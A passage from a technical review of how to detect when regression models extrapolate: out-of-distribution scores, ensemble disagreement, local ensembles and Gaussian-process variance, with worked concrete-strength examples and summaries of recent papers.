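One score can mark an input as highly unusual while another marks the same input as typical. This example has three new inputs and ten training inputs in two clusters, one at 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 and the other at 8, 8.5, 9, 9.5 and 10. The density column uses a normal kernel with a bandwidth of 0.5.

| New input | Range check | Mahalanobis distance | Mean distance to 3 nearest | $-\log$ density |
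|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (inside a cluster) | Pass | 0.94 | 0.40 | 1.6 |
| 5 (in the gap) | Pass | 0 | 3.17 | 19.8 |
| 12 (beyond the data) | Flag | 1.72 | 2.50 | 10.5 |

The mean of the training inputs is exactly 5, so the Mahalanobis distance there is zero, lower than at any of the training inputs. A mean and a covariance describe a single cloud centred on the mean, but there are no training inputs there. The nearest-neighbour distance and the density both rank the gap as the most unusual of the three places.

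That ranking depends on settings the analyst chooses. With a bandwidth of 3, the density is 0.056 in the gap and 0.067 at 1.2, so it barely distinguishes the gap from the inside of a cluster. With $k = 10$, the mean distance is 4.0 in the gap and 4.2 at 1.2, so the gap looks slightly more familiar than the inside of a cluster.

### Scores computed inside a network

Distance between raw inputs is a poor measure of how unusual a photograph or simulated flow field is, because shifting a picture by a few pixels changes thousands of numbers but not what the picture shows. Practitioners therefore often compute the same scores on the network's internal features, usually the values $z(x)$ in its last hidden layer. Deep nearest neighbours, for instance, uses the formula for $d_k$ with $z(x)$ in place of $x$.

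Training encourages a network to keep only the information that helps it predict the training outcomes. A new input can therefore have the same internal features as a familiar one, a problem called feature collapse. Suppose a network has learned to predict concrete strength from a single internal feature, the ratio of water to cement. A mix with 180 kg of water and 360 kg of cement per cubic metre has a ratio of 0.5, and so does a very lean mix with 60 kg and 120 kg. If every training mix was rich in cement, the lean mix is new, but no distance or density computed from that feature can distinguish it from a familiar mix with the same ratio.

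Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested a network trained to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart. It classified 95% of test pictures correctly. When they showed it dogs, which it had not been trained on, the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

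They also estimated how much of this loss a better distance measure could recover. Using the internal features of networks trained on ImageNet, they trained a linear classifier to separate familiar pictures from novel ones. A real detector could not be trained this way because the novel pictures are not available in advance. The classifier still made errors on the hardest set of novel pictures, even with features from a very large network pre-trained on internet-scale data. A more flexible classifier might have done a little better, but the result suggests that the features lack some of the information needed to tell novel pictures from familiar ones.

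Detection also suffers when features unrelated to the novelty add noise to the distance. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions in feature space that best revealed a given kind of novel image, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions chosen for one kind of novelty made detection of other kinds worse, so an analyst cannot choose them without knowing what kind to expect.

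### Two errors that follow from ignoring the outcome

None of the four formulas contains $y$. They measure how rare an input is among the training inputs, and two errors follow directly.

One is an alarm on harmless novelty. Suppose the data include the number of the machine that tested each specimen, which ran from 1 to 5 in training and is unrelated to strength. A specimen tested on machine 40 is far outside the training data on all four scores, but a model that gives the machine number no weight predicts its strength just as accurately as for machines 1 to 5. Whether the novelty is harmless therefore depends on the fitted model as well as on the true relationship. If the model had fitted a chance slope of 0.1 MPa per machine number, the move from machine 3 to machine 40 would shift the prediction by 3.7 MPa, and the alarm would be justified.

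The scores can also miss a change in the relation between inputs and outputs when the inputs stay familiar. If $P(Y \mid X)$ changes and $P(X)$ does not, the scores have the same distribution before and after the change, so their AUROC for telling the two periods apart is 0.5, however large the model's errors have become. The winter air sensor came close to this case.

### Do these methods answer the wrong question?

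Li and colleagues argue that the problem is more basic than a poor choice of distance. People use OOD detectors to find out whether an input comes from a different distribution, but the scores measure other things. Feature-based scores measure how far an input's internal features are from those of the training data, and confidence-based scores measure how unsure a classifier is about which of its known classes to pick. A classifier can be unsure about an ambiguous photograph of a familiar kind of object, and it can confidently label a dog as a truck if it was never trained on dogs.

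A direct estimate of the density $p(x)$ seems to avoid this, since it involves no classifier. Li and colleagues reply that it answers a different question again. By Bayes' rule, the odds that $x$ is out of distribution are proportional to

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x)},$$

and knowing the denominator alone does not give the ratio. They illustrate this with familiar inputs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and novel ones from a normal distribution with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The ratio is $e^{2x-2}$. At $x = 3$ it is about 55, and at $x = -3$ it is about 0.0003, so the first input is probably novel and the second almost certainly familiar. The density of the familiar inputs is the same at both points. Ranking inputs by that density, even with a perfect model of it, gives an AUROC of 0.86, while ranking them by $x$ itself gives 0.92.

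Density also depends on how one represents the input. Suppose the ages of concrete specimens are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 28 days. The density per day is 28 times as high at day 1 as at day 28, but the density per unit of log-age is the same at both. The ratio of two distributions' densities at a given age would be the same on either scale. Li and colleagues give an example of too much detail. If the training data contain 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 of cat, with as many dogs as cats overall, a model that captures the frequency of each breed rates a typical dog as 100 times more unusual than a typical cat.

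The best reply has two parts, and the experiments leave room for it because none of them tests a regression model.

Computing the ratio requires an assumption about how novel inputs are distributed. If an analyst assumes they are spread evenly over the input space, $p(x \mid \text{OOD})$ is constant, and ranking inputs by the ratio is the same as ranking them by rarity. That assumption makes little sense for photographs, but it is more reasonable for a surrogate model with eight inputs, where an engineer can specify the range of designs under consideration and the scale on which to measure them.

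Second, a user of a regression model rarely needs to know which distribution an input came from, only whether the prediction is good. Li and colleagues themselves note that in many applications people want a model to cope with mild shifts, not to flag them, so merging different inputs is not always a defect. If strength depends only on the ratio of water to cement, a network is right to treat a lean mix like a rich one. But if very lean mixes behave differently, the same merging hides a large error, and training data without lean mixes cannot show which is the case. The reply therefore supports using such scores but makes their task harder, because they now have to track error, and rarity alone often fails to do that. Three recent methods try to bring the regression task into the score.

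### Neighbours chosen by the fitted model

Lu and Ishwaran (2025), in *General OOD Detection via Model-aware and Subspace-aware Variable Priority*, aim to discount changes in features that do not matter for the prediction. Their method, outPro, starts from a random forest, an average of many decision trees. Each tree divides the input space into boxes by thresholds on the features. The steps are:

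1. Fit the forest, and select the set $S$ of features that matter for the outcome, each with an importance weight.
2. For a new input $x$, find the box in each tree that contains it.
3. For each box and each feature $s$ in $S$, remove the box's limits on $s$. Let $n_s(x_i)$ be the number of boxes widened along $s$ that contain the training point $x_i$.
4. Give each training point the weight

$$W(x_i) = n(x_i) \sum_{s \in S} p_s (1 - p_s), \qquad n(x_i) = \sum_{s \in S} n_s(x_i), \quad p_s = \frac{n_s(x_i)}{n(x_i)}.$$

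5. Take the training points with the largest weights, typically 50 or more, and average their distances from $x$, using only the features in $S$ and their importance weights.

The weight favours training points that are close to $x$ on every important feature. For example, with one box and three important features, a point inside all three widened boxes has counts (1, 1, 1) and weight 2. A point inside only two has counts (0, 1, 1) and weight 1, even if its ordinary distance from $x$ is the same.

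Lu and Ishwaran compared several versions of outPro with eleven other scores. In a simulation with ten inputs, five of them irrelevant, they shifted the most predictive input and counted a case as anomalous if the shifted value fell outside the range from 0 to 1. OutPro did best for shifts of up to half a standard deviation, but its lead was much smaller for larger shifts. The comparison did not include a simple range check, which would have reproduced these labels almost perfectly.

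They then used 61 regression datasets with 10 to 124 features and created three kinds of anomaly. outPro had the best average ranks for unusual combinations of features and for values beyond the observed range. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance ranked first for extreme values within the range, as expected, because a Mahalanobis distance also defined the labels. On five gene-expression datasets with 475 to 881 features and at most 240 patients, outPro again did better than the alternatives. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance could not be used on these datasets because a covariance matrix has no inverse when features outnumber cases.

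These results show that outPro detects changes in important features. Lu and Ishwaran artificially changed only the most predictive tenth of the features, which suits a method that uses only such features, and they did not test whether the flagged predictions were wrong. They say outPro targets inputs for which $P(Y \mid X)$ has changed in regions the model relies on, but the score uses only the new input and the training data, so it cannot detect such a change when the input resembles the training data.

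Selecting features also makes the score miss some unusual inputs. If every training specimen cured at 20 °C, the forest cannot learn that temperature matters, so $S$ leaves it out. A specimen that cured at 5 °C then gets an ordinary score, even though cold slows hardening and a range check on temperature would have flagged it.

### The likelihood of an input together with its prediction

Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025), in *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, score the pair of the input and the model's prediction. They train the regression model as usual. Separately, they train a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to turn noise into realistic data, on the training pairs $(x, y)$. For a new input they compute the prediction $y_{\text{pred}}$ and then use the diffusion model to estimate

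$$\log p(x, y_{\text{pred}}) = \log p(x) + \log p(y_{\text{pred}} \mid x).$$

The first term measures how rare the input is. The second is low when the prediction is unlike the training outcomes for similar inputs. A case triggers the alarm if its total is more than 1.5 standard deviations below the median for a small sample of training cases.

A short argument motivates the score. Let $\varepsilon$ be the model's average loss on the training distribution, and choose $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. By Markov's inequality, the loss exceeds $\varepsilon^\alpha$ with probability at most $\varepsilon^{1-\alpha}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, for example, at most 1% of cases have a loss above 0.01. With further assumptions about the density, Raonić and colleagues arrive at

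$$\log(\text{loss}) \le \alpha \log \varepsilon - \log p(x, y_{\text{pred}}) + \text{a small term}.$$

A high likelihood therefore implies a small loss, but the loss at a low likelihood may be large or small, so false alarms should be more common than misses. However, this argument uses probabilities under the training distribution, which shifted inputs do not follow. Raonić and colleagues call the relation heuristic and rely on experiments to support it.

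Those experiments label a case as a large error if its actual prediction error exceeds the 95th percentile for ordinary cases. The most informative test used simulated fluid flow, with training on three families of starting conditions and testing on six. The joint likelihood classified 94.7% of cases correctly, with an AUROC of 0.992, while the likelihood of the input alone classified only 40.4% correctly.

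Much of the difference comes from one family, flows built from sine waves. These flows were part of the training data and received the highest input likelihoods, but the model's errors on them were large because they were too hard to predict for it to learn from the available simulations. Raonić and colleagues left this family out when they set the thresholds, so their definition of an ordinary error already reflected knowledge of where the model had failed.

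Results on other tasks were good but less striking. For waves with a wider range of starting conditions than in training, the AUROC was 0.936. About 4% of all test cases had a large error but no alarm, and about 10.5% had an alarm but a small error, which fits the one-sided argument. For humidity forecasts by a model trained on South America and tested on four regions, the AUROC was 0.992. Four other statistics from the same joint diffusion model scored between 0.989 and 0.998 on that task, which suggests that including the prediction matters more than using the likelihood.

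A wrong prediction can also be plausible. When Raonić and colleagues scored several regression models on the wave problem, one had higher likelihoods than two others but also larger errors, so the score cannot be used to choose between models. Adding the prediction to the score also does not help when the relation between inputs and true outputs drifts, because the drift changes neither the input nor the prediction.

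### Paths that bend for unfamiliar inputs

Tsakonas, Ivaldi and Mouret (2026), in *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation*, build the detection of unusual inputs into the predictor. They use flow matching, in which a network makes a prediction by moving a random starting point $z_0$ step by step to a final value $\hat y$. The velocity at each step depends on the input $x$. In training, the network learns to match the constant velocity $u = y - z_0$ of a straight line from the starting point to the true outcome $y$. Such a network tends to produce smooth, nearly straight paths for unusual inputs too, so the shape of the path can't be used to detect them.

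Their method, Diverging Flows, changes the training. For each training input $x$, it searches within a small radius for a perturbed input $\tilde x$ at which the network matches $u$ worst. It then adds a penalty

$$\max\big(0, \; \lVert u - v(x) \rVert - \lVert u - v(\tilde x) \rVert + m \big),$$

where $v$ is the network's velocity. The penalty disappears once the velocity at the perturbed input is worse than the velocity at the real input by at least the margin $m$. A similar penalty acts on the direction of the velocity. The network thus learns to follow efficient paths for training inputs and inefficient ones just outside them. At the time of prediction, the score adds up the gaps between the path $z_t$ and the straight line joining its two ends:

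$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{D} \big\lVert z_{t_i} - \big[(1-t_i) z_0 + t_i \hat y\big] \big\rVert_1,$$

with $N$ steps and $D$ output dimensions. A conformal threshold on ordinary inputs sets the false-alarm rate.

Tsakonas and colleagues tested this on forecasts of surface temperature six hours ahead, using artificial hot spots in cold regions as the unusual inputs. The score detected these inputs with an AUROC of 0.991. The same score on an ordinary flow model reached only 0.599, so the added penalties produce the signal. The variance of an ensemble of three flow models reached 0.863. The penalties hardly changed forecast error on normal inputs, although the ensemble was more accurate than both the penalized model and a single ordinary one. On a small synthetic problem, predicting movement along a spiral, the score's AUROC was 0.998.

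The labels in these tests record whether an input lay outside the training data, not whether the forecast was wrong. The training also penalises good behaviour at every perturbed input, even where an ordinary model would have predicted well. The score is therefore a better indicator of whether an input is outside the training data than of whether the model will predict badly, and it can still flag unusual inputs that the model handles well.

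It is also sensitive to its settings. On the temperature task, the AUROC fell to 0.67 or 0.72 with small margins and to 0.64 with a large search radius. Replacing the search with standard image distortions gave 0.73, though the same distortions worked better than the search on handwritten digits. Forecast accuracy on normal inputs stayed nearly the same across most of these settings, so an engineer can't use it to tell that the detector has stopped working. Finding good settings requires examples of unusual inputs, and later inputs may be unusual in a different way.

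## Ensemble disagreement: how far models trained on the same data differ

An ensemble is a set of models trained on the same data but with some arbitrary difference, such as the random numbers used to start training. The models should make nearly the same prediction where the data determine the answer. Elsewhere their predictions differ, and the size of the spread can serve as a warning. The spread can be computed without outcomes, as an out-of-distribution score can, but it also depends on how the models use each input. For example, an unfamiliar testing machine's number does not increase the spread if every model ignores that number.

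### How to make an ensemble

The usual recipe for neural networks, called a deep ensemble, comes from Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*:

1. Choose a network with two outputs for each input, a mean $\mu(x)$ and a noise variance $\sigma^2(x)$.
2. Start $M$ copies, typically five, from different random weights.
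3. Train each copy separately on the whole training set, with the cases in a different random order.
4. Average the copies' means to get the prediction.

For each training case, the network pays the penalty

$$\frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2(x) + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}.$$

Raising $\sigma^2$ reduces the loss from a large error but increases the logarithmic term, so $\sigma^2$ tends to settle near the usual squared error at similar inputs.

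A bootstrap ensemble varies the data instead. From $N$ training cases, the modeller draws $N$ at random with replacement for each member, so some cases appear several times and about 37% are left out. This suits models such as linear regression, which would otherwise give the same fit every time. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bootstrapping made neural networks worse. Random starting weights already lead networks to different solutions, and bootstrapping leaves each network with fewer distinct examples to learn from.

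The total variance of a deep ensemble's prediction splits into two parts:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}}(x) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2(x)}_{\text{average noise}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(\mu_m(x)-\bar\mu(x)\big)^2}_{\text{spread of the means}}.$$

Suppose five networks predict 38, 39, 40, 41 and 42 MPa for a young concrete specimen, each with a noise variance of 9. The variance of the five means is 2, so the total variance is 11. For an old specimen, they predict 44, 50, 55, 60 and 66 MPa with the same noise variance. The variance of the means is then 58.4 and the total is 67.4, which raises the total standard deviation from 3.3 to 8.2 MPa.

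Researchers call the average of the members' noise variances "aleatoric" uncertainty and the spread of their means "epistemic" uncertainty. Only the spread measures how much the members disagree, so people use it to detect extrapolation. Each network learns the noise variance as a function of the input, and extrapolates it beyond the data just as it extrapolates the mean.

### What the spread measures

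The gap within a model class, as defined earlier, is the largest difference between any two functions in the class that fit the data. An ensemble contains only a handful of functions from the class, all produced by one training procedure. If they all fit the data, no two of them can differ by more than the gap, but they may differ by far less. A large spread is therefore good evidence that the data do not determine the answer, while a small spread is much weaker evidence that they do.

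Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, works out the spread exactly for linear models with more weights than training cases. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights only along directions that the training inputs span. In every other direction, each member keeps its random starting weights. If those have standard deviation $\alpha$, the variance of the predictions at an input $x$ is

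$$\alpha^2 \lVert P x \rVert^2,$$

where $Px$ is the part of $x$ that lies outside the span of the training inputs.

The concrete mixes in the training data all contain half as much water as cement, so every training input lies along the direction (2, 1), and the perpendicular direction, (1, −2), is free. With amounts measured in units of 100 kg, a new mix with 4 units of cement and 2 of water has no component in the free direction, so all members agree on it. A mix with 4 units of cement and 1 of water has a component of length 0.89 in that direction. The standard deviation of the predictions for this mix is 0.09 MPa if $\alpha = 0.1$ and 8.9 MPa if $\alpha = 10$, even though the data and the true strength are the same in both cases.

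So the spread is zero where the data determine the prediction and positive elsewhere, which makes it useful for ranking. But its size depends on a training setting unrelated to concrete. Young tested the formula on ensembles of 256 models, each with 60 weights, trained on the same 20 cases. The measured variances matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%.

Training can also remove almost all of the disagreement. Young shows this with networks trained on many simulated tasks to predict from whatever small dataset they receive. In each task, a hidden coin decides whether the outcome at a new input is usually 1 or usually 0, and the dataset contains no information about the coin. The best available prediction is 50%, so every network learns to give it. The disagreement among eight networks fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035, while the true uncertainty due to the coin stayed at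 0.368 (all in nats, a unit of information). The 50% prediction is still well calibrated, but the low disagreement would mislead a user who looked at nothing else.

Ordinary deep ensembles lie somewhere between these two cases. In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) studied a simplified network in which only the last layer learns. They prove that the average of infinitely many such networks, each with more features than training cases, is the same function as a single infinitely wide network. The variance around that average is then the expected squared difference between a network and its infinitely wide version. It therefore measures how much the prediction would change if the network were larger, rather than how many answers the data allow.

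Some architectures leave the members little room to differ. A graph neural network predicts values at the nodes of a graph, such as traffic speeds on a road network, by repeatedly mixing each node's information with that of its neighbours. Its members agree at the training nodes because they fit the known values there, and their predictions change little from one neighbour to the next, so they cannot drift far apart in between. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, turned this argument into a bound. If the members fit the training nodes exactly, the sum of their variances over all nodes is at most

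$$\frac{\rho - E_{\min}}{\lambda}.$$

Here $\rho$ limits how much the predictions vary between neighbours on average, $E_{\min}$ is the least variation that still fits the training values, and $\lambda$ is small when some nodes are poorly connected to the training nodes.

Vieira and colleagues compared several methods on traffic speeds. An ensemble of five networks had a typical error of 13.6, against 16.4 for a forecast that gave the training mean and variance everywhere. But the ensemble did worse on a score that also accounts for the stated uncertainty, with 2.39 against 1.37 (lower is better). Its uncertainty was low almost everywhere and sometimes peaked at the training nodes, where it should have been lowest. On other datasets, a network made by averaging the members' weights generally did worse than a single member. This suggests that the members had quite different weights but computed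 nearly the same function, so different weights do not guarantee different predictions.

### Local ensembles: the spread around one trained network

Often an engineer has a single trained network and no budget to train twenty. Madras and colleagues estimate the spread from that one network, by asking which changes to its weights would leave the fit to the training data almost untouched. They call the set of slightly changed networks a local ensemble. The steps are:

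1. Take the trained weights and consider how the training loss curves around them. The matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, describes this curvature. Its eigenvectors with large eigenvalues are the directions in which the loss rises steeply, and the others are nearly flat.
2. Find the $m$ steepest directions and put them in the columns of a matrix $U$. An algorithm called the Lanczos iteration does this without ever writing out the full Hessian.
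3. For a test input $x'$, compute the gradient $g(x')$, which lists how much the prediction changes for a small change in each weight.
4. Remove from $g(x')$ everything that lies in the steep directions. The length of the remainder is the score:

$$\mathcal{E}_m(x') = \big\lVert (I - UU^\top)\, g(x') \big\rVert.$$

A small random step $\Delta$ in the flat directions produces another network that fits the training data about equally well, but changes the prediction at $x'$ by roughly $g(x')\cdot\Delta$. If the steps have variance $\varepsilon$ in every flat direction, the standard deviation of the prediction is $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ times the score.

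In the example of the linear model of concrete, the gradient of the prediction is the input, and the only steep direction is (2, 1). The score is 0 for the mix with the familiar ratio and 0.89 for the one with less water. This score is $\lVert Px \rVert$ from Young's formula, without the arbitrary factor $\alpha$.

Real networks have no clean boundary between steep and flat directions, so the analyst has to choose $m$. If $m$ is too small, the score comes out too high because it counts directions that the data constrain, and if $m$ is too large, the score misses some unconstrained directions. Madras and colleagues compared the score with the actual spread of 20 networks trained from different seeds. The correlation was 0.87 for wine quality, 0.76 for both house prices and the age of abalone, and 0.50 for diabetes.

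They also tested whether the score can detect unusual combinations of ordinary values. They added columns to each of these datasets, made each new column a fixed combination of two existing columns in the training data, and broke that link in some of the test cases. Local ensembles detected these cases better than the distance to the nearest known input did, whether they measured that distance between raw inputs or inside the network.

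The score did less well on photographs of faces. The networks learned to recognise one attribute from pictures in which it always appeared with another, such as eyeglasses. On pictures that separated the two, the networks were wrong at least 90% of the time. The better of two versions of the score detected these pictures with an AUROC of 0.77, 0.68, 0.58 and 0.52 in the four settings, and the last two are little or no better than guessing. This may be because no path of nearly constant training loss connects a network that relies on eyeglasses to one that ignores them. Madras and colleagues acknowledge that a local ensemble covers only the area around one solution, while separately trained networks can reach several.

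### Gaussian processes: spread that grows by construction

A Gaussian process does not depend on a handful of members. It starts from a probability distribution over functions and updates it with the data, so its variance is the spread of an infinite ensemble. The starting distribution depends on a kernel $k(x,x')$, which specifies how closely the function's values at two inputs go together. With training inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the variance at a new input is

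$$v(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}(x)^\top (\mathbf{K}+\sigma^2 \mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{k}(x),$$

where $\mathbf{k}(x)$ holds the kernel values between $x$ and the training inputs, and $\mathbf{K}$ those among the training inputs. The first term is the variance before any data, and the second is the reduction due to the data. For the most common kernels, the reduction fades to nothing far from the training inputs.

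The modeller has to assume how quickly an observation's influence fades with distance. A common kernel is $\exp(-d^2/2\ell^2)$ for two inputs at distance $d$, with a length scale $\ell$. After one exact observation, the variance at distance $d$ from it is $1-e^{-d^2/\ell^2}$. Suppose the observation is the strength of a concrete specimen at 28 days. With a length scale of 10 days, the variance is back to 99% of its value before the observation by day 50. With a length scale of 100 days, it is only 32% of that value at day 90. Neither percentage depends on the concrete's actual strength at those ages. Modellers usually choose $\ell$ to fit the training data, which assumes that strength varies about as quickly after day 28 as it did before.

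Butler, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Prediction with Gaussian Process Knowledge Scores*, rescale this variance to a "knowledge score" between 0 and 1, which is the share of the starting variance that the data have removed. In the concrete example, the score at day 90 is almost 0 with the short length scale and 0.68 with the long one. They tested the score on the average electricity use of 370 Portuguese households, training on the first 1,000 readings and forecasting the later ones. The score fell as the forecast returned to its default, and they judged the forecasts useful for only a few days. They describe the exact cut-off as a heuristic choice.

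The variance also never exceeds its starting value. Once an input is a few length scales from the training data, moving it ten times as far away does not change the variance, even if the error keeps growing.

The variance of a deep ensemble can differ from that of a Gaussian process. Dern and colleagues show that in their simplified networks the two variances are proportional if the network's random features follow a Gaussian distribution. With the more realistic ReLU features, the variances differed substantially across the input range. In a one-dimensional example, Haußmann and colleagues found that a Gaussian process, a Bayesian neural network and an ensemble whose members repel one another during training gave similar error bands inside the range of the data but visibly different ones outside it.

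### How members come to agree outside the data

Ensemble members can go wrong together by continuing in similar straight lines outside the data. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and the input itself for a positive one. Such a network is piecewise linear, so along any straight path out of the data, its output is a straight line after the last kink. Suppose the truth is $y = x$ up to 1 and flat afterwards, the training data end at 1, and the members continue from there in straight lines whose slopes average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.02. At input 11 they predict 11 on average, with a spread of 0.2 and an error of 10. The spread grows with distance, but it is a fiftieth of the error. Members that continue the steep part of an inverse-square curve go wrong together in the same way.

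In an ensemble of decision trees, the spread does not grow with distance from the training data. Beyond its last split, each tree predicts a constant, the average of its outermost leaf, so a 90-day specimen and a 900-day specimen of the same mix get the same spread. That spread comes from chance differences between the bootstrap samples, and it shrinks as the outermost leaves fill with more data. Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees*, note that such predictions can never leave the range of the training outcomes and are often overconfident. They put a Gaussian process in each leaf and switch it on gradually as an input moves away from the leaf's training cases, so the predictions again depend on a kernel.

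Predictions from networks with bounded units can level off too. The hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Its value is 0.995 at 3 and 0.99999 at 6, so doubling an input of 3 barely changes the output. If the units of every member saturate like this, each member's prediction becomes nearly constant and the spread stops growing. Saturation explains a plateau in the spread more easily than a fall, since the members' predictions can settle at constants that are far apart.

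### Uncertainty that falls while errors grow

Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, followed ensembles step by step out of their training data. An interatomic potential predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them from their positions. The neural versions are surrogates for slow quantum-mechanical calculations. The data were 4,788 arrangements of carbon atoms in diamond, graphite and graphene, mostly from simulations of the heated materials, and 90% of them served for training. The main network had three hidden layers of 128 tanh units. The researchers built four ensembles of 100 models each:

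- **Bootstrap:** each network trains on a different resample of the arrangements.
- **Random initialisation:** each network starts from different weights and trains on the same data.
- **Dropout:** each member is the same trained network with a different random selection of units switched off, about a tenth of them.
- **Snapshots:** the members are copies of one network, saved every 100 passes through the data late in its training.

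On held-out arrangements, the four ensembles performed similarly, with energy errors between 6 and 9 meV per atom and an average spread about as large as the average error. However, the bootstrap ensemble was overconfident about forces. Kurniawan and colleagues suspect that its resamples differed too little because successive snapshots of a simulation resemble one another. In the other three ensembles, the spread was only weakly correlated with the error, even though these arrangements were similar to the training data.

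They then stretched and compressed each crystal by up to 10% and compared the predicted energies with quantum-mechanical ones. For graphene and graphite near their natural spacing, the quantum-mechanical energies lay within one standard deviation of the prediction. Under strong distortion, the error grew faster than the spread of the predictions. For diamond, most of the quantum-mechanical energies lay more than one standard deviation from the prediction, and the predicted energy levelled off under stretching when it should have risen. A map of the atoms' surroundings showed that strongly compressed graphene and graphite lay outside the training data, and that the diamond crystals barely overlapped with it.

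Further out, the spread rose modestly at first, then levelled off or fell while the error kept growing. This happened with all four ensembles and all three materials, though for graphene and graphite it took distortions of up to 20%. SchNet, a graph network trained on the same data, was also overconfident outside that data, and in some cases its spread levelled off too. A spread that rises and then falls has the same value at two very different distances from the training data, so no threshold can separate mild extrapolation from extreme extrapolation.

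Saturation of the tanh units does not by itself explain why the spread of the bootstrap ensemble for graphene drops at an extreme spacing of 2.0 Å. Kurniawan and colleagues examined the outputs of the last hidden layer, which clustered near −1 and 1 at 2.0 Å, where the spread was low, and were more dispersed at 2.3 Å, where it was high. But the outputs also clustered near −1 and 1 around the natural spacing, well inside the training data. Kurniawan and colleagues leave the cause open and suggest trying other activation functions, which would be a more direct test.

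Ensemble disagreement can fail to track error on unfamiliar data, or grow too little to reflect it. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports that disagreement among five networks ranked their errors with a correlation of 0.678 on familiar data and 0.027 on unfamiliar data. *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (2026) found that the spread in a surrogate for fusion experiments increased with the Mahalanobis distance from the training data, but the intervals built from it were still too narrow for the most extreme cases.

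### Would more varied members help?

When ensemble members are too alike, one remedy is to train them to differ. *Deep Anti-Regularized Ensembles provide reliable out-of-distribution uncertainty quantification* (de Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues, 2023) makes the best case for this. The method rewards large weights, which standard training often penalises. A term in the objective pushes a network's weights up whenever its training loss is below a threshold, and switches off when the loss rises above it. Weights that matter for the training data cannot grow much without worsening the fit, but weights attached to features that the training data hardly activate can grow freely. These weights make the members disagree when a new input does activate those features. In tests on regression and classification, de Mathelin and colleagues report significantly better uncertainty estimates outside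 the training data than those of other recent ensembles.

Traffic data from Vieira and colleagues also offer some support. A Bayesian version of the graph network, which samples weights around one solution, scored 1.32, while the deep ensemble scored 2.39.

In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) examined nearly 600 ensembles of neural network classifiers. They found that encouraging diversity often made ensembles of large networks worse, while discouraging it often did no harm. Mixing architectures and training methods avoided the harm, but using larger networks improved performance far more. Kurniawan and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they raised the share of units that dropout switches off. The error bands for stretched diamond widened and came closer to the actual errors, but under compression neither the errors nor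 the bands changed much. At 80% dropout, the network could no longer learn the shape of the energy curve.

The two sides mostly measure different things, so they disagree less than it seems. Abe and colleagues measured how well the ensemble predicts, and an engineer might accept slightly worse predictions in exchange for better detection of extrapolation. The threshold on the training loss in de Mathelin and colleagues' method is a way to limit how much worse the predictions get. Their results are more relevant to extrapolation, and they make it plausible that greater variety among the models reduces the number of silent failures.

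Variety does not add information about the new region, though. For linear models with centred, uncorrelated inputs, de Mathelin and colleagues derive the variance of the weight on input $k$ as

$$\max\!\left(\frac{c}{s_k^2} - \theta_k^2,\; 0\right),$$

where $s_k^2$ is the variance of that input in the training data, $\theta_k$ its true weight, and $c$ a number that grows with the training loss the user tolerates. An irrelevant input has $\theta_k = 0$, so it adds $c\,x_k^2/s_k^2$ to the variance of the prediction. That is $c$ times the squared number of standard deviations from the mean, the same sum that gives the Mahalanobis distance when inputs are uncorrelated. If the testing machines in the training data were numbers 1 to 5 in equal shares, machine 40 is 26 standard deviations from their mean, and the members now disagree strongly about a specimen whose strength has nothing to do with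 the machine.

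## Where the three signals contradict one another

Conformal intervals, out-of-distribution scores and ensemble spreads measure different things, so one can flag an input that another does not. A model with two coefficients is enough to show this, and readers can check its numbers by hand.

### A line fitted to a parabola

The training inputs cover the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, the truth is $y = x^2$ without noise, and the model is the least-squares straight line. Its slope is the covariance of $x$ and $x^2$ divided by the variance of $x$. Both equal 1/12, so the slope is 1. The line has to pass through the average input, 1/2, and the average outcome, 1/3, which gives

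$$f(x) = x - \tfrac{1}{6}, \qquad x^2 - f(x) = \left(x - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 - \tfrac{1}{12}.$$

The line is 0.167 too low at both ends of the data and 0.083 too high in the middle. The largest 10% of absolute errors occur within 0.05 of either end. With a large calibration set, the 90% conformal half-width is therefore about 0.119 at every input, which is the error at $x = 0.95$.

The out-of-distribution score in this example is the distance from the mean in standard deviations, and one standard deviation is 0.289. The ensemble consists of lines fitted to bootstrap resamples of 100 training points. Its spread at $x$ is approximately

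$$\sqrt{0.0075^2 + 0.0324^2\,(x - 0.5)^2},$$

where the first number is the uncertainty in the height of the line at the centre and the second is the uncertainty in its slope.

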